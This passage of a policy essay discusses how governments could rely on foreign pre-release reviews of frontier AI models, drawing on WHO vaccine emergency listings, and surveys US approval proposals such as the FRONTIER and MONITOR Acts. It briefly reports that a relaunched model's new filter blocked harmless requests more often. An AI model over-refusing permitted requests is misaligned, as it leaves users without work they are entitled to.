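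Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as an outside researcher would have to. They picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. Their estimates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 using OpenAI's private data. A national institute, even in a small country, could do the same with any model it can send questions to, and might get better results from recent chats in its country's languages, shared with users' consent.

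### Are new models urgent?

WHO's emergency procedure was for a serious disease that existing products had failed to stop. Most AI releases are not emergencies by that standard. Many countries waiting for AstraZeneca's vaccine had no vaccine at all, while people waiting for a new AI model can still use the old one. Launch dates depend on developers' business plans, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* criticizes companies for too often putting their bottom line ahead of safety.

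Anthropic chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, so it would be strange to call a model too urgent for a three-week review abroad. When the June order cut off access to Fable 5 for what Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called "hundreds of millions of people", the company apologized for the disruption to its customers but did not claim that anyone had been seriously harmed.

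People who consider fast AI releases urgent point to computer defence. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If that is right, a hospital that gets such a model three weeks late spends three more weeks unaware of flaws the model could have found. Rival developers and the makers of open-weight models will not wait for a review, and attackers can use whatever they release. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) accepts that concern about cyberattacks is legitimate but calls government approval before release the wrong response.

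Weaker models, including a Chinese one, could do the same work as Fable 5, which weakens the arguments both for withholding it and for releasing it quickly. If attackers already have that ability, keeping Fable 5 off the market protects few people. But defenders have it too, and could have found the same flaws without Fable 5. The defensive case for a fast release is strong only when the new model finds important flaws that older ones miss.

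The point about rivals is also weaker than it looks. Because other models will appear regardless, refusing one may not prevent much harm, which lowers H in the rule above. But this does not show that anybody loses much by waiting, so L stays the same.

The commercial explanation seems right for most general releases, and the defensive argument seems right for a small group of users with exposed systems. This supports early access for those users more than for everyone. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the American think tank Third Way, proposes such an order, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first. Scarce vaccines were usually given out in a similar order, with health workers and older people before healthy young adults.

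### What a rule for emergency reliance would contain

A government could write its own rule for relying on someone else's review when it decides whether to use a new AI model. The vaccine cases suggest six parts for that rule.

The rule needs a trigger so that a launch date alone does not count as an emergency. The responsible minister would have to name the harm that continues while the country waits and explain why the models already in use cannot prevent it. A better writing assistant could not meet that test, but a wave of AI-assisted attacks like the one Britain reported in November could, if the new model finds flaws that the old ones miss.

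The permission should also expire. WHO's listings lasted a year, which was long even for AstraZeneca's vaccine, because its estimated risk of clots rose several times over within weeks. For a frontier model, a sensible limit might be 60 days, or until the developer replaces the model if that happens sooner. An official would have to review the new evidence before renewing the permission. The ministry should plan for the end date, because switching off a hospital system overnight could do more damage than leaving the model running.

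Access to the report is the condition a government should be least willing to give up. When Anvisa asked other regulators for their assessments of Sputnik V, it got almost nothing, and 61 approvals turned out to be much weaker evidence than they seemed. Brazil's law sensibly gave Anvisa more time when the foreign report was missing. A rule for AI could go further and close the fast route to any model without a report. The ministry would need to see the test conditions and any unresolved issues, which the reviewer could share in confidence, as the FDA did with South Africa. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on trust in institutions, and the same applies to verdicts about AI.

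A short local check would cover what the foreign reviewer could not know. Officials would confirm that the model is the version described in the report, test its safeguards in the country's own languages and run it on a copy of the system it will work with. Such a check can become a formality. India's, which covered 100 people for seven days, could not have found the rare harms that mattered. But a good check is worth having. In the invented AI example, suppose a five-day check would catch 20% of wrong verdicts and the full 20-day review would catch 30%. The short check would then catch two-thirds as many in a quarter of the time.

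| Invented option | Cost of waiting | Harm prevented, on average | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely at once | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Five-day check | $1m | $4m | $3m |
| Full 20-day review | $4m | $6m | $2m |

The extra 15 days cost $3 million and prevent only another $2 million of harm. Regulators can thus often combine reliance with review, and the best approach may be to check the few things most likely to differ locally.

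Developers would also have to give notice of changes. Bharat Biotech changed how it made Covaxin without telling WHO or India's regulator, and countries could not tell which doses the change affected. AI developers can change their products much more easily than vaccine makers. When Fable 5 came back, its new filter blocked harmless requests more often and passed whatever it blocked to an older model. A hospital that had tested it on 10 June was now using a noticeably different service. The change was meant to make the model safer, so the rule should allow such updates but require a version number and a plain description. WHO received hundreds of submissions about vaccines it had already listed, more than a small ministry could read, so the rule should cover only changes that could affect the review.

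Last, the country needs a withdrawal instruction that it can follow. FDA's decisions on the Baltimore batches gave countries one, but WHO's notice about Covaxin did not. An instruction about a model should specify the version, the uses to stop, the deadline and whether work the model has already done needs checking. For a downloaded model, the government would need a list of the public bodies running copies, because only those bodies can switch them off. The country also needs an alternative. South Africa had one when it halted AstraZeneca's vaccine, but Congo had none. A ministry that adopts a new model in a hurry should keep the old one working.

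A government can impose these requirements on its own offices immediately, but it cannot order a developer in California or a testing body in London to cooperate. It could write the developer's duties into purchase contracts, and small countries would have more bargaining power if they bought together, as they did through COVAX. It would have to negotiate with the testing body for access to its report.

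### Published proposals for approving frontier models

Most current proposals are American and would govern the American market. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that the body would test for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, a broader range than the administration's cyber benchmark covers. A Lawfare contributor had proposed a similar body in April.

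Proposals in Congress would go further. Under the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, the largest developers would each have to hire a private verifier licensed by the government. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even if only the developer was using it, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models.

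By 4 December two stronger bills had joined a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before release.

Two older papers set out more complete systems. *Certified Safe* (2024) borrows from the way American regulators certify aircraft. A developer would need permission to start training a very large model, and would then have to show through agreed experiments that the model met every requirement for use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that national regulators could eventually authorize releases based on independent tests, while an international agency harmonized their rules.

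| Proposal | Reviewer | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis plan | Industry-funded body under federal supervision | Voluntary review at first |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce secretary can suspend a model |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Approval needed before release |
| Sexton | Commerce Department's testing centre or licensed verifiers | A model that fails stays off the market |
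| *Certified Safe* | Regulator, on the model of aviation | Approval before training and before use |
| Belfield | Independent testers, including national AI institutes | National regulators could authorize release |

A foreign government can rely on a system only if that system produces a decision. Sexton mainly criticizes the July FRONTIER Act for never requiring anyone to decide, before a model's release, whether to block it. Under that act, a foreign ministry would learn of an emergency order but would have no finding to use on the day of release. The MONITOR Act would give it a clear yes or no. Sexton also wants the tests to be as transparent as practicable and the decisions to be time-bound and reversible, which is the closest match to a WHO emergency listing.

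Some in the industry now want binding rules. In June, Amodei called for outside audits of models above a certain size and for the power to block or reverse unsafe releases, Coin Insider reported. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for independent assessment and for evaluation "gates" before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

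The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that if developers cannot predict their own models' failures, a government certificate gives "at most a false sense of security". It adds that established companies can afford compliance more easily than start-ups. The concern about false security is fair for governments that rely on foreign approvals, because their citizens may take an approval as proof of safety. It is a weaker argument against testing, since WHO listed vaccines because their likely benefits outweighed their risks, without guaranteeing that they were safe.

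The libertarian Cato Institute also dislikes licensing but considers the present informal American system worse in some ways, because it has no public standard, no published reasons and no means of appeal. A foreign government would need the same things to judge an American decision. Any licensing law would face challenges in court, and *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines the risks under constitutional free speech protections and administrative law.

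California's law takes a lighter approach. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it as letting companies design their own safety practices but requiring them to disclose the evidence, which officials can then verify. This could make more evidence available to foreign governments, although it doesn't produce a verdict.

Funding may matter as much as the legal design. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. An underfunded reviewer is more likely to miss something, and every country that relied on it would repeat the mistake. Belfield's international agency would spread the work more widely, and countries would have a reason to join if membership gave them access to advanced chips. However, Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

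The next change should come sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Other governments will benefit if they can read the auditors' findings.
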